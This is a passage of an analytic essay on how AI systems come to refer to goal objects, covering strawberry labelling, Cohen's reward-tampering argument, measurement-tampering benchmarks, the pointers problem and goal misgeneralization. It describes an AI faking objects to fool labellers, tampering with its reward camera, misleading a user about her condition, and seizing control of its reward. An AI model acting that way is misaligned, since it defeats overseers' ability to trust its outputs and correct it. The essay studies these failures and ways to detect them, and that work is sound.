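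Selection theories rely on history instead. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, some rabbits have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze, so those rabbits survive more often. The neurons might then be about dogs, because dogs are what matters to the rabbits. A critic can answer that neurons sensitive to anything that looks like a dog would have spread just as well. The usual reply is that only dogs eat rabbits, but that may suggest the neurons are about a certain sort of predator.

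It may also be unclear which concept a learner has acquired. If a fox had appeared on the last day of training, it would have triggered the learner's "dog" state, so perhaps the learner had acquired the concept "dog or fox". For a network, the answer depends partly on the labels. Training would have adjusted the network if the fox had been labelled correctly, but would have reinforced the error if the labeller had mistaken the fox for a dog.

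Peter Schulte's solution to the distality problem adds constancy mechanisms to a selection theory. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson illustrates these mechanisms with a tennis ball that seems to stay the same size as it flies towards you, even though its image on the retina grows. Many retinal patterns lead to the same state, so the state can't be about any one of them, and the obvious alternative is that it's about the ball's real size. A strawberry concept that a model learned from photographs taken at many distances, angles and light levels would have a similar structure. This is probably the best philosophical argument that varied pictures help a concept refer to the object.

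But the state might still be about a long list of patterns joined by "or". Schulte rules this out by stipulating that a state is about its most natural cause, meaning the least disjunctive one. When two causes are equally natural, he chooses the more immediate one. For example, suppose an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads evolved to snap at red insects because they need potassium. On Schulte's view, the toad's state is about a red speck, not potassium-rich food.

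Garson's first objection is that Schulte's case for constancy mechanisms really supports a broader idea, published by Fred Dretske in 1986, that any mechanism will do if it leads from several kinds of input to one state. An animal might detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and since either is enough, the state is about neither the sight nor the sound. Second, Garson finds the stipulation about natural causes ad hoc and prefers Dretske's observation that some animals keep learning new signs. A kangaroo rat that already recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound might learn their smell, so no fixed list of sensory patterns captures what its state is about over time. Third, he thinks the red insect belongs to a different problem, since everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect and the dispute is over which property it represents the insect as having.

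Dretske's idea suggests how cross-modal grounding could help in a way that a single photograph can't. If the word "strawberry", the sight of the fruit and its feel in a gripper all lead to one state, it is harder to argue that the state represents any one of them. The idea also supports calling CLIP's answer a mistake, since the written word and the gadget's appearance are both signs of an iPod, and the word misled the model.

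It has limits, though. Unlike the kangaroo rat, a model whose weights no longer change can't permanently learn new signs. The signs of a strawberry may also share more than one cause. In Yudkowsky's room, for example, User1's decision to put an object on the pedestal is a cause of its appearance in the webcam, its feel and its label.

### Why the label fits better

These philosophers wanted to know which link in the chain a state is about. Yudkowsky argues that a capable learner has a reason to settle on a link that the teachers didn't intend. In his example, User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Neither strawberries nor User2's beliefs explain that label. To predict the labels as well as possible, the AI has to consider whether there is a banana peel on the control room floor. If fakes get past User2, it also has to model what makes a person take something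 for a strawberry. A concept of whatever gets the button pressed can allow for all of these influences, including real strawberries, while a concept of strawberries leaves out what happens further down the chain.

We can calculate how large this advantage might be. Suppose User2 labels 1,000 objects and gets 10 of them wrong. A hypothesis can be scored by the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual labels, in units called nats, with scores closer to zero being better. The hypothesis "the label tracks the strawberry, with 1% error" scores

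990 × ln 0.99 + 10 × ln 0.01 ≈ −9.9 − 46.1 = −56.0

A rival hypothesis includes a model of User2 good enough to predict every label, mistakes included, with 99.9% confidence. It scores

1,000 × ln 0.999 ≈ −1.0

The rival leads by 55 nats, or about 79 bits (55 / ln 2). Suppose the learner favors simple hypotheses by halving a hypothesis's initial probability for every extra bit needed to state it. The rival remains more probable unless it takes about 79 more bits to state, which is roughly ten characters of text at eight bits each.

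A full model of a person's psychology would take far more than that. But an AI that already models people for other purposes could refer to that model, which takes far fewer bits. The rival's lead also grows with the amount of data. At the same error rate, it would be about 790 bits with 10,000 labels and about 79,000 bits with a million.

The rival gains much of an advantage only if the mistakes have a pattern. If they are random, it has to include a list of them, which takes about 78 bits because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 labels out of 1,000. That uses up almost all of its lead, and the list wouldn't help to predict new labels. A rival that predicted only five of the ten mistakes, and allowed for 0.5% error, would still lead by about 35 bits. It would win if those five had a common cause that took fewer bits than that to describe.

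Better pictures don't remove the lead. For each hypothesis H, the probability of all the data is

Pr(images, labels | H) = Pr(images) × Pr(labels | images, H)

The hypotheses differ only in how the labels are produced, so the images are equally probable under both, and that probability cancels out. If developers double the resolution or add a second camera, the new images are also equally probable under both hypotheses, and the ten wrong labels are still wrong.

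Sharper images can even increase the rival hypothesis's advantage. Suppose User2 mistakes a plastic strawberry for a real one, and the webcam is too blurry for the AI to tell the difference. The strawberry hypothesis then predicts the label User2 gives. With a better camera, the AI can tell that the object is plastic, so the strawberry hypothesis wrongly predicts the opposite label.

Correct labels would remove the rival hypothesis's lead. If User2 had made no mistakes, both hypotheses could predict all 1,000 labels with 99.9% confidence, and both would score −1. A preference for simplicity would then presumably favour the hypothesis about strawberries. But the rival would still fit the data, and it would score higher again once fakes began to fool User2.

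Real networks don't compare hypotheses this way. Training changes their weights in small steps and may end before they learn to predict rare mistakes. Yudkowsky's claim concerns a learner that understands the whole chain, which is why he expects the problem to appear late. An AI might understand strawberries during development and User2's psychology only afterwards. The calculation also covers only which concept best predicts the labels, and that concept would still have to become what the system pursues.

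Letting the AI test the hypotheses itself makes things worse, because if it makes a fake good enough to fool User2, she presses the button, which counts as evidence for the button hypothesis. Yudkowsky suggests having the AI ask in words whether people meant strawberries or things that people believe are strawberries. A more cautious AI could keep its plans close to the examples, for instance by getting the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket.

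Developers might also restrict the learner to simple, direct relations between the object and the label. Yudkowsky worries that the learner could still end up modeling User2, by treating whether the object would fool her as a very complicated "property" of the object. One of his suggestions is to stop the strawberry concept from becoming any more complex once the AI has learned it well enough. He thinks the problem may well be solvable.

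### When the label is a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that bring it more of a numerical reward. The reward plays the same role as User2's button. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never tell whether the goal is the reward itself or the thing the reward is about. Developers may send a large reward because something in the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

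In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which always correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent could suppose that its reward is the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model, or the number that reaches the camera, which he calls the proximal model. He took the terms from the philosophical problem of distal content. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models fit all the data equally well, just as both hypotheses do when the labels contain no errors.

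The agent can test the two models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the distal model is wrong. No similar test could count against the proximal model, because everything the agent learns about its reward has to come through the camera.

The podcast's hosts asked whether developers could hold up the paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need a signal for this, such as a button. The proximal model could then become "the number that reaches the camera, unless someone presses the button", which is slightly longer but would still fit the training data. He would like researchers to investigate whether enough additions of this kind could make the proximal model too complicated for an agent to consider. In the strawberry calculation,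 the aim would be to increase the number of bits needed to describe the proximal model.

Cohen's argument depends on six assumptions about very advanced agents, and most of them have known ways to fail.

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | It acts on habits that training reinforced, without considering where reward comes from |
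| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Developers design it to expect the worst from anything new, or to stay close to human behaviour |
| It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the distal model | Its world is very narrow, like a chessboard |
| Testing the two models costs it little | It cares only about the next few rewards |
| With enough possible actions, it can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out | The agent and its operator stay physically sealed in until the rewards it cares about have ended |
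| It will probably beat a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win | AI never becomes that capable |

The first four assumptions are enough for the agent to run the test and adopt the proximal model. Cohen needs the other two for his larger conclusion that the agent would seize control of whatever provides its reward and that people couldn't stop it.

He gives a chess-playing agent as his own example of where the third assumption fails. For that agent, "winning brings reward" is a far simpler model than one in which it is on Earth and a computer there simulates chess games and records who won. But an agent that works in the real world already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he estimates a 10% chance that, if developers make no effort to break any of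 the assumptions, every one of their dangerously advanced agents would still break at least one. He describes his estimates as deliberately optimistic.

Alex Turner and others object that a trained agent doesn't pursue reward. In their view, reward helps shape the agent, much as a breeder's choices shape dogs, and the agent may just behave in the ways that training selected for. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to work out what raises the score in each new game, so it has to treat the score as evidence of what it should do. Critics also point out that people don't devote their lives to stimulating the reward signals in their brains. Cohen answers that people have many innate drives that they did not learn from reward, so they are a poor guide to agents trained only on reward.

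The video game example shows that some tasks require an agent to treat an observation as evidence about its goal, but it is less convincing for an agent that learned a fixed skill in training and receives no reward once in use. An agent could also work out that interfering with the camera would bring more reward and still not do it, just as a person can believe a drug would feel wonderful and refuse to take it.

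### The diamond and the sensors

A model that predicts labels well might represent both the object and the label. If so, developers may be able to ignore the model's label prediction and read the fact about the object from the model's internal states. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing this. In each, several measurements usually match some fact, but occasionally all of them are wrong.

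The simplest set consists of short computer programs about a vault that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each take several actions, and then three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements. The task is to distinguish programs where the diamond is still in the vault from programs where it is gone but all three measurements indicate that it is there.

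Developers have 5,000 trusted examples, which are simple enough for people to be sure that the measurements are correct. They also have 20,000 untrusted examples, 10% of which are fakes that pass all three measurements, but the detector gets no labels showing which ones are fake. The trusted examples are like error-free labels, but they cover only the easy cases.

The detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Roger and colleagues' upper bound is the score of a model trained on the true answers. Most of their detectors are probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal states as input. One probe learns to recognise cases where the measurements disagree with one another, since these may contain traces of failed tampering. Another method erases the direction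 in the internal states that corresponds to "all the measurements are positive", then trains a probe on the trusted examples in the hope that it will detect the diamond instead.

The middle column below gives a similar score for how well the model predicted whether all the measurements would be positive, which is a different task from detecting fakes.

| The fact to be detected | Score for predicting the measurements | How well detection worked |
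|---|---|---|
| Whether the diamond is in the vault | 0.93 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Whether an AI in a story meets its profit target | 0.91 | The probe for disagreement did best, but fell far short of a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Whether a passage of text meets a condition | 0.75 | The probe for disagreement clearly beat the baselines, but not by enough to approach the ceiling |
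| Whether a computer program is correct | 0.80 | No method closed much of the gap between the baselines and the ceiling |

The diamond results are encouraging, but it is unclear how encouraging. Roger and colleagues say in one place that the four successful methods come close to the ceiling, and in another that they do not. They also consider the diamond programs their least realistic data.

On the stories, some probes trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate fakes as more genuine than the real thing. This is a reason to be careful about relying on easy cases. The weak results for computer programs are harder to interpret, because the model wasn't very good at predicting the measurements there and did poorly even with the true answers. Its internal states may not have contained the necessary information.

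Later work has tested a related approach on "quirky" language models, which researchers train to give systematically wrong answers when the name Bob appears in the prompt and correct answers when the name Alice does. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes a detector that needs no examples of wrong answers. It collects the outputs of probes at every layer of the model into a list of numbers x, and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists for Alice's easy questions. The score for a new question is its distance from those cases,

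√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

A large distance suggests that the model reached its answer in an unusual way. But a hard question may be unusual even when the answer is honest, just as a real diamond may sit in a vault unlike any in the trusted examples. The test therefore compares Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many kinds of these detectors. Some separated the two kinds of case very well on particular tasks, but none worked for every model and task. They think the approach may be good enough when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to test them.

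## Goal concepts that cannot be photographed

Photographs can provide evidence about strawberries because strawberries have a recognisable appearance. But developers also give AI systems instructions that contain words such as "harm", "consent", "honest" and "what the user wants", and a photograph may not show whether these words apply. Suppose two photographs show a woman riding off on her neighbour's bicycle. The neighbour lent it to her in one case and she stole it in the other, but the pictures could be identical pixel for pixel. The difference lies in an earlier conversation and in what she and the neighbour each understood by it.

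Perception can still help with such words. Pictures of burns and bruises provide information about harm, and a video with sound might include the neighbour saying yes. But a surgeon's incision can look like an injury, and people sometimes say yes because of a threat that no camera recorded. Xu and colleagues' ratings also suggest that this help is limited, since GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for qualities closely tied to vision.

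Baggio and Murphy limit causal-historical accounts of reference to names and natural kinds. They think words like "democracy" and "love" lead back to concepts that organise information from people's knowledge, bodily states and actions, rather than to things in the world. In one of their examples, John and James are hunting each other. We might say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and James chased John skilfully but not athletically. Both sentences describe the same event, which can't be both skilful and unskilful, so Baggio and Murphy conclude that the words reflect how people think about the event. A less drastic explanation is that the event included two performances, each with its own qualities. Even so, someone watching a film of the hunt would need to know what counts as skill to tell which man had it.

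### "Good" on another planet

The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that causal contact can fix what moral words refer to. He thought "good" refers to the property that causally regulates how people use the word, and suggested that this property is a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life. If he is right, a model might learn what "good" refers to from many examples of people living well or badly, much as it might learn what "strawberry" refers to from many examples of strawberries.

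Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons objected with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, modelled on Putnam's planet where "water" refers to XYZ. A blog post, *moral twin earth* (2011), uses the word "right" as its example. Suppose people on Earth praise actions, and call them "right", because those actions maximise happiness. On the causal theory, "right" then refers to maximising happiness. People on Moral Twin Earth are very similar and also call the actions they praise "right", but their use of the word depends on something else, such as whether an action respects certain duties. On the same theory, their "right" refers to respecting those duties.

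Suppose someone breaks a promise because breaking it will make several other people happier. A visitor from Earth says this was right, and a local says it wasn't. According to the causal theory, both statements are true and the speakers don't disagree, just as Putnam's speakers don't disagree about water. But they do seem to disagree about what the person should have done. Horgan and Timmons conclude that causal regulation can't determine what moral words refer to.

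The same problem could affect a trained model. Engineers on the two planets might train models on identical videos in which people have labelled different actions "right". Each model would learn the local labels, and both could refer correctly under the causal theory. If Horgan and Timmons are correct, at least one model may have learned only what people on its planet believe to be right.

*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (2018) replies that the objection never applied to Boyd's own theory, which also has a condition about knowledge. Roughly, a word refers to a property only if people's contact with that property tends to make their beliefs truer of it over time. So a word on Moral Twin Earth doesn't refer to duties just because duties currently influence what people there say. If both communities are gradually learning about the same property, their words refer to it, and one community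 may simply have made more mistakes so far. Horgan and Timmons could presumably change the story so that each community gradually learns about a different property. It would then be less obvious that the two speakers are arguing about the same question.

Other replies dispute what the thought experiment shows. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell suggest that the speakers are really disagreeing about how to use the word "right". Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, argues that people's reactions to this story aren't the right sort of evidence to constrain theories about the meaning of moral words.

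*Good on Twin Earth* (2014) proposes, as a compromise, that moral words refer to whatever morally significant kinds regulate people's moral beliefs, and that finding these kinds is a task for moral theory. It proposes this because people defer to scientists about what water is, but not about what is just, and they change their minds about justice as their moral theories change. On this view, images could help a model recognize facts that a moral theory treats as relevant, such as whether someone is in pain, but they couldn't replace the theory.

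### Valuing what nobody observes

Some objectives avoid the dispute about moral words but still concern things that nobody can see directly. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls one difficulty with such objectives the pointers problem. People's eyes and ears receive only light and sound, from which people infer hidden causes such as trees, cars and other people's moods. Statisticians call these hidden causes latent variables.

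Most of what people value is hidden in this sense. Someone who wants a friend to be happy isn't satisfied if the friend only looks happy. People may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living well, even though they will never find out. To serve these wishes, an AI has to aim at the hidden variables themselves rather than anyone's estimates of them. But the variables belong to a person's picture of the world, and the AI's picture may contain nothing that matches them. The AI may predict events badly if it adopts the person's picture, but part of its objective may be undefined if it keeps its own. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, the person's hidden variables correspond to in the world or in another picture of it.

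In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds for her to rank. She ranks any world low if its news photographs show mass graves, but she doesn't notice massacres that never made the news. The AI could conclude that she wants massacres kept out of the news. It could choose more informative pictures only if it had already learned that she cares about the massacres themselves.

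Abram Demski, in *The Pointers Problem*, uses the example of depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Mia wants an AI to help her stop being depressed. In her picture of the world, half of the people in her situation are depressed, and depression causes both poor sleep and low mood. Each symptom has a probability of 0.9 in someone who is depressed and 0.1 in someone who isn't, and the two symptoms have no other connection. The probability of having both is therefore

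0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

The AI's picture contains the two symptoms, which make each other worse, but no condition that causes them. It gives each combination of symptoms the same probability that Mia's picture gives it.

| Symptoms | Probability in both pictures | Mia's estimate that she is depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep and low mood | 0.41 | 99% |
| Poor sleep only | 0.09 | 50% |
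| Low mood only | 0.09 | 50% |
| Neither | 0.41 | 1% |

Suppose Mia sleeps well but has a low mood. She thinks she either is or isn't depressed, with even chances. The AI's world model represents only her sleep and mood, so once it knows both, it has nothing left to find out. A camera in her bedroom could measure her sleep more accurately, but it wouldn't add a variable for depression. The AI could interpret "not depressed" as having neither symptom, not having a low mood, or having at most one symptom, and these interpretations differ for some combinations of symptoms. If the AI instead tried to lower Mia's own estimate of the chance that she is depressed, it would succeed by convincing her that she was cured.

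A doctor could test the two pictures by treating only Mia's insomnia, which should improve her mood if the AI's picture is right but not if hers is. If her mood does improve, Mia has been wrong about depression. She presumably still wants something close to what she asked for, but she would have to work out what that is.

Demski thinks Mia need not believe that her own understanding is the best available. If a psychiatrist had won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression, she might trust the psychiatrist's judgement about her condition over her own, and she could come to trust an AI in the same way. Demski therefore suggests that an AI should use whatever models people would accept, by their own standards, as better at tracking what they care about. The AI's estimates must be tested against the truth as Mia understands it rather than against her estimates, because the AI could make her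 estimates match its own by misleading her.

Demski also separates five problems that people tend to discuss together. Wentworth was mainly concerned with ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things an agent believes exist.

| Problem | Mia's case |
|---|---|
| Amplified values: people can't fully evaluate their options | Mia approves a treatment plan without being able to consider all its effects |
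| Compressed pointers: a short instruction has to stand for complicated values | "Do what Mia wants" leaves the AI to learn nearly everything else |
| Identifiability: behaviour fits many different values | Mia skips her treatment because she doesn't want it, or because she doubts that it works |
| Ontology mismatch: the AI's picture contains different things | The AI's picture has symptoms but no depression |
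| Manipulation: an AI can change what people want | The AI persuades Mia to stop minding her low mood |

Wentworth also asks what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If ghosts don't exist, the AI may seem to have nothing to do. Demski gives a harder case, in which someone believes that honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives matter because they keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy. If this person learned that ghosts don't exist, they might keep these values without the explanation, abandon them, or keep only those they would have held anyway. They might not trust their first reaction, and they couldn't find out by observation which response was right.

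The main objection to Wentworth's account is that an advanced AI will know what people mean by their words, and even what wiser versions of them would want the words to refer to. People could then point to happiness or depression just by using the English word. Wentworth answers that understanding isn't enough. Suppose developers train an AI to get a button pressed, and someone promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still supply a design with side effects that nobody will notice until the button is pressed. His critic replies that this is a problem of motivation, since an alien could talk with people until it fully understood human happiness and still not care about it.

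The critic is right to separate the two problems, and the objection is stronger now that language models handle ordinary words so well. But it doesn't settle Mia's case, because she hasn't decided what "depressed" should cover if her picture is wrong. An AI that understood her perfectly would know this, and the best it could do might be to explain what it had found and ask her.

### When translation is guaranteed

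In some cases, one agent's hidden variable is certain to have a counterpart in another agent's model of the world. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a condition for this. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each variable must account for the whole connection between the observations, so that once its value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Alice can be sure that her variable can be worked out from Bob's, whatever variable he uses, only if X₁ alone determines hers and X₂ alone does too.

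This condition is necessary because Bob could use X₁ as his variable, since once X₁ is known, being told it again adds nothing about X₂. Alice's variable must then be recoverable from X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her variable must be recoverable from X₂ as well. The condition is also sufficient, because a variable that accounts for the whole connection between the observations must contain any information that both of them contain. Temperature, for example, can be recovered from either of two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium, and once it is known, the details of one part provide no information about the other.

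Mia's depression doesn't meet the condition, because from her sleep alone she can be only 90% sure whether she is depressed. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, down from 1 bit before she knew anything, and the exact theorem requires zero. Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, in which a small remaining uncertainty makes the translation slightly imperfect.

The theorem suggests that pictures help with some concepts more than others partly because they provide several separate pieces of evidence for those concepts. Different patches of a photograph can each reveal a bicycle's colour, and photographs from two sides may each be enough to recognise a strawberry. There is rarely as much evidence of consent, and there may be only a single remark. The theorem's guarantee also requires the concept to account for everything that connects the two photographs, and "strawberry"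 alone leaves out the shared ripeness and lighting.

### A diamond without carbon

A precise physical definition might seem to avoid these problems. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on an AI alignment reference site, describes a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Its programmers can define the amount of diamond exactly, as the number of carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

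Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, and their AI can represent only worlds made of indivisible atoms. It represents a carbon atom as a basic object with the code 6 and a list of the atoms bonded to it. To measure diamond, it counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. Then the AI's instruments detect the effects of nuclear and quantum physics, which it can't represent directly. The simplest explanation open to it is that a huge computer, made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. Diamonds on Earth would then contain no carbon by the AI's definition, so it would try to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation.

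A person who wanted diamonds would just decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls the task of getting an AI to do this the utility rebinding problem. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a way to do it. If U gives the value of each state in the old model, and φ translates each state s of the new model into the old one, the AI can value s at

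U(φ(s))

The translation depends only on the structure of the two models, not their labels. The aim is to choose φ so that the two models' predictions are as similar as possible.

Even an accurate translation may leave a value judgment to make. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, but it forms the same kinds of bonds. A translation based on chemical predictions would presumably count it as carbon, though the people who wanted the diamonds may or may not want it included. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People could agree about every part of a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the chimpanzee.

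Asking the AI for pictures of diamonds wouldn't help, because it could take over its own webcam and show itself such pictures. Arbital suggests the goal might instead refer to whatever causes the pictures, but then the AI's model would have to represent causes in a form the goal could refer to.

A commenter on the page argues that the problem is an artifact of the example, because nobody would build a real AI by writing out a model of physics and marking the diamonds in it. The commenter argues that an AI that had learned from experience what a programmer is could apply the same method under a new physical theory, but still thinks that getting an AI to care about things in the world is a real problem.

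This is a good reply for models trained on images and text, since their concept of diamond probably doesn't depend on one theory of atoms. But according to Arbital, the trouble would probably start well before an AI discovers new physics, when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. A learned concept could change for that reason too.

The diamond AI starts with a human definition and later loses track of it. But if a model's concepts don't correspond to human ones, as Coelho Mollo and Millière think possible, developers may have the wrong concept from the start. For example, if raters mark down harmful answers, rude answers and answers that could get the company sued, a model might develop one internal state for all three. If developers then labelled that state "harm" and built a goal on it, the AI would avoid rudeness and lawsuits as if they were harm.

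### Do human-like concepts help?

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. The group's earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), tests the idea with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches what someone does and infers what they value. These programs usually assume that the person understands the situation. If someone stands in a bike lane without realising what it is, the program may infer that they want a bicycle to hit them.

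In the experiment, simulated walkers crossed grids to reach a pink or a yellow square. Some blocks in their way had gaps they could walk through, but certain walkers treated every block as solid. In the hardest case, a walker that preferred pink but ignored the gaps could reach pink in only one of three grids, and went to yellow in the other two. A program that inferred only values inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow. A program that also modeled whether the walker understood the gaps inferred the correct preference, pink.

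Rane and colleagues asked 100 people to make the same judgements. In the hardest case, 70% were right about which square the walker preferred, compared with 98% or 99% in each of the other three. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with those of the program that considered the walker's understanding, and at 0.757 with those of the other program. These correlations are based on only four cases. The successful program also had to choose between only two ways of understanding the grid, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple model wouldn't be enough outside the experiment.

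They also derive an upper limit on how much performance could suffer if a program ignores a person's misunderstanding:

γ · R · d / (1 − γ)²

Here R is the size of the largest reward, and d measures how far the person's beliefs about the effects of actions differ from the truth. The discount rate γ is below 1 and is higher when later rewards matter more. If γ is 0.9, the limit is 90 times R × d, and if γ is 0.99, it is 9,900 times R × d. A small misunderstanding could therefore cause a large loss when later rewards count for almost as much as immediate ones, although typical losses may be far below the limit.

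Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied moral words more directly in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay for a taxi ride. Two hundred people rated how similar the actions were, and another 200 rated them for ten qualities, including morality, honesty and compassion, with 20 people for each quality. Wynn and colleagues also obtained similarity ratings or measurements from 20 language models, and measured how human-like each model was by correlating these with people's similarity ratings.

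They then gave each model's similarities to a simple learning program. The program chose actions from one half of the list, received people's ratings as rewards, and used the similarities to estimate the value of other actions. After 1,000 choices, it moved on to the 25 actions it hadn't tried, without further feedback. The table gives the correlation between how human-like the similarities were and how well the program did on these new actions. A bad action is one that people rated below 50 out of 100.

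| Quality | Correlation with average rating | Correlation with number of bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 (not significant) | 0.22 (not significant) |

The program generally made better choices when its similarities were more human-like. While it was still learning about morality, it also chose slightly more bad actions when this was so, but Wynn and colleagues found that these were mostly just below the cutoff and that severely bad actions became rarer. As a check, they replaced the similarities with ones based on the number of characters in each description. The average morality rating on new actions was 52 with these similarities, compared with 71 with people's own. Gradually adjusting each language model's similarities towards people's also improved the results,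 so the correlations don't just reflect other differences between the models.

However, the similarity ratings may already contain some of what the program was supposed to learn. People may consider stealing a quarter similar to refusing to pay a taxi driver partly because both are wrong. The raters were also all English-speaking internet users from the United States, and their ratings reduced each quality to one average number. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticises inverse reinforcement learning for a similar simplification. It argues that human values form a hierarchy, and that a single scale loses the relations between them. For example, someone might value honesty for its own sake and punctuality only because it is considerate, but equal scores would hide this difference.

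Wynn and colleagues used only written descriptions of actions and didn't set out to test the effect of images. The two models whose similarities were closest to people's, GPT-4 (0.40) and GPT-4o (0.36), had trained on images as well as text. But they differ from the other models in many other ways, and a small model trained only on text reached 0.32.

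## When a model knows the object but pursues a shortcut

A system with accurate, human-like concepts may still act on something else, as the AI in the pedestal example did when it pursued button presses. Researchers have produced simple versions of this failure in video games and robots. In a few cases, they also checked whether the trained network had the relevant concept but didn't use it, or never had it.

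### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that learned to play it from screen images by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dealt competently with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

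Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training, even though the reward was correct throughout. This requires training that is varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that coincides with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Most realistic training meets both conditions.

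An agent that fails at a task may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may just have broken down. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were optimising some reward with how probable it would be if it weren't optimising anything. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for a path that led steadily to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for a path on which the agent got stuck.

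Success rates can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small lead may have come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's critic, the part that estimates how much reward to expect. Over 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic had apparently learned to associate the wall with reward, while the part that chooses actions had learned to move right. Neither test settles whether the network detects coins,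 since it could detect them without associating them with reward.

A companion experiment with mazes gives better evidence. The agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top right corner, and later it often went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined the network of such an agent and found several channels that track the cheese's location, so the network had this information even though the agent often went to the corner.

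Misgeneralisation fell sharply when just 2% of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere. But variety in training helps only with the distinctions it covers. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and it went for the gem 89% of the time.

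All of these agents learned from images and their own actions, yet they still pursued shortcuts. However, they received no instructions, and a robot that has to respond to words might be under more pressure to track the right object.

### What it costs to ignore an instruction

*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses information theory to work out how much a robot model that learns by copying recorded movements loses if it ignores its instructions.

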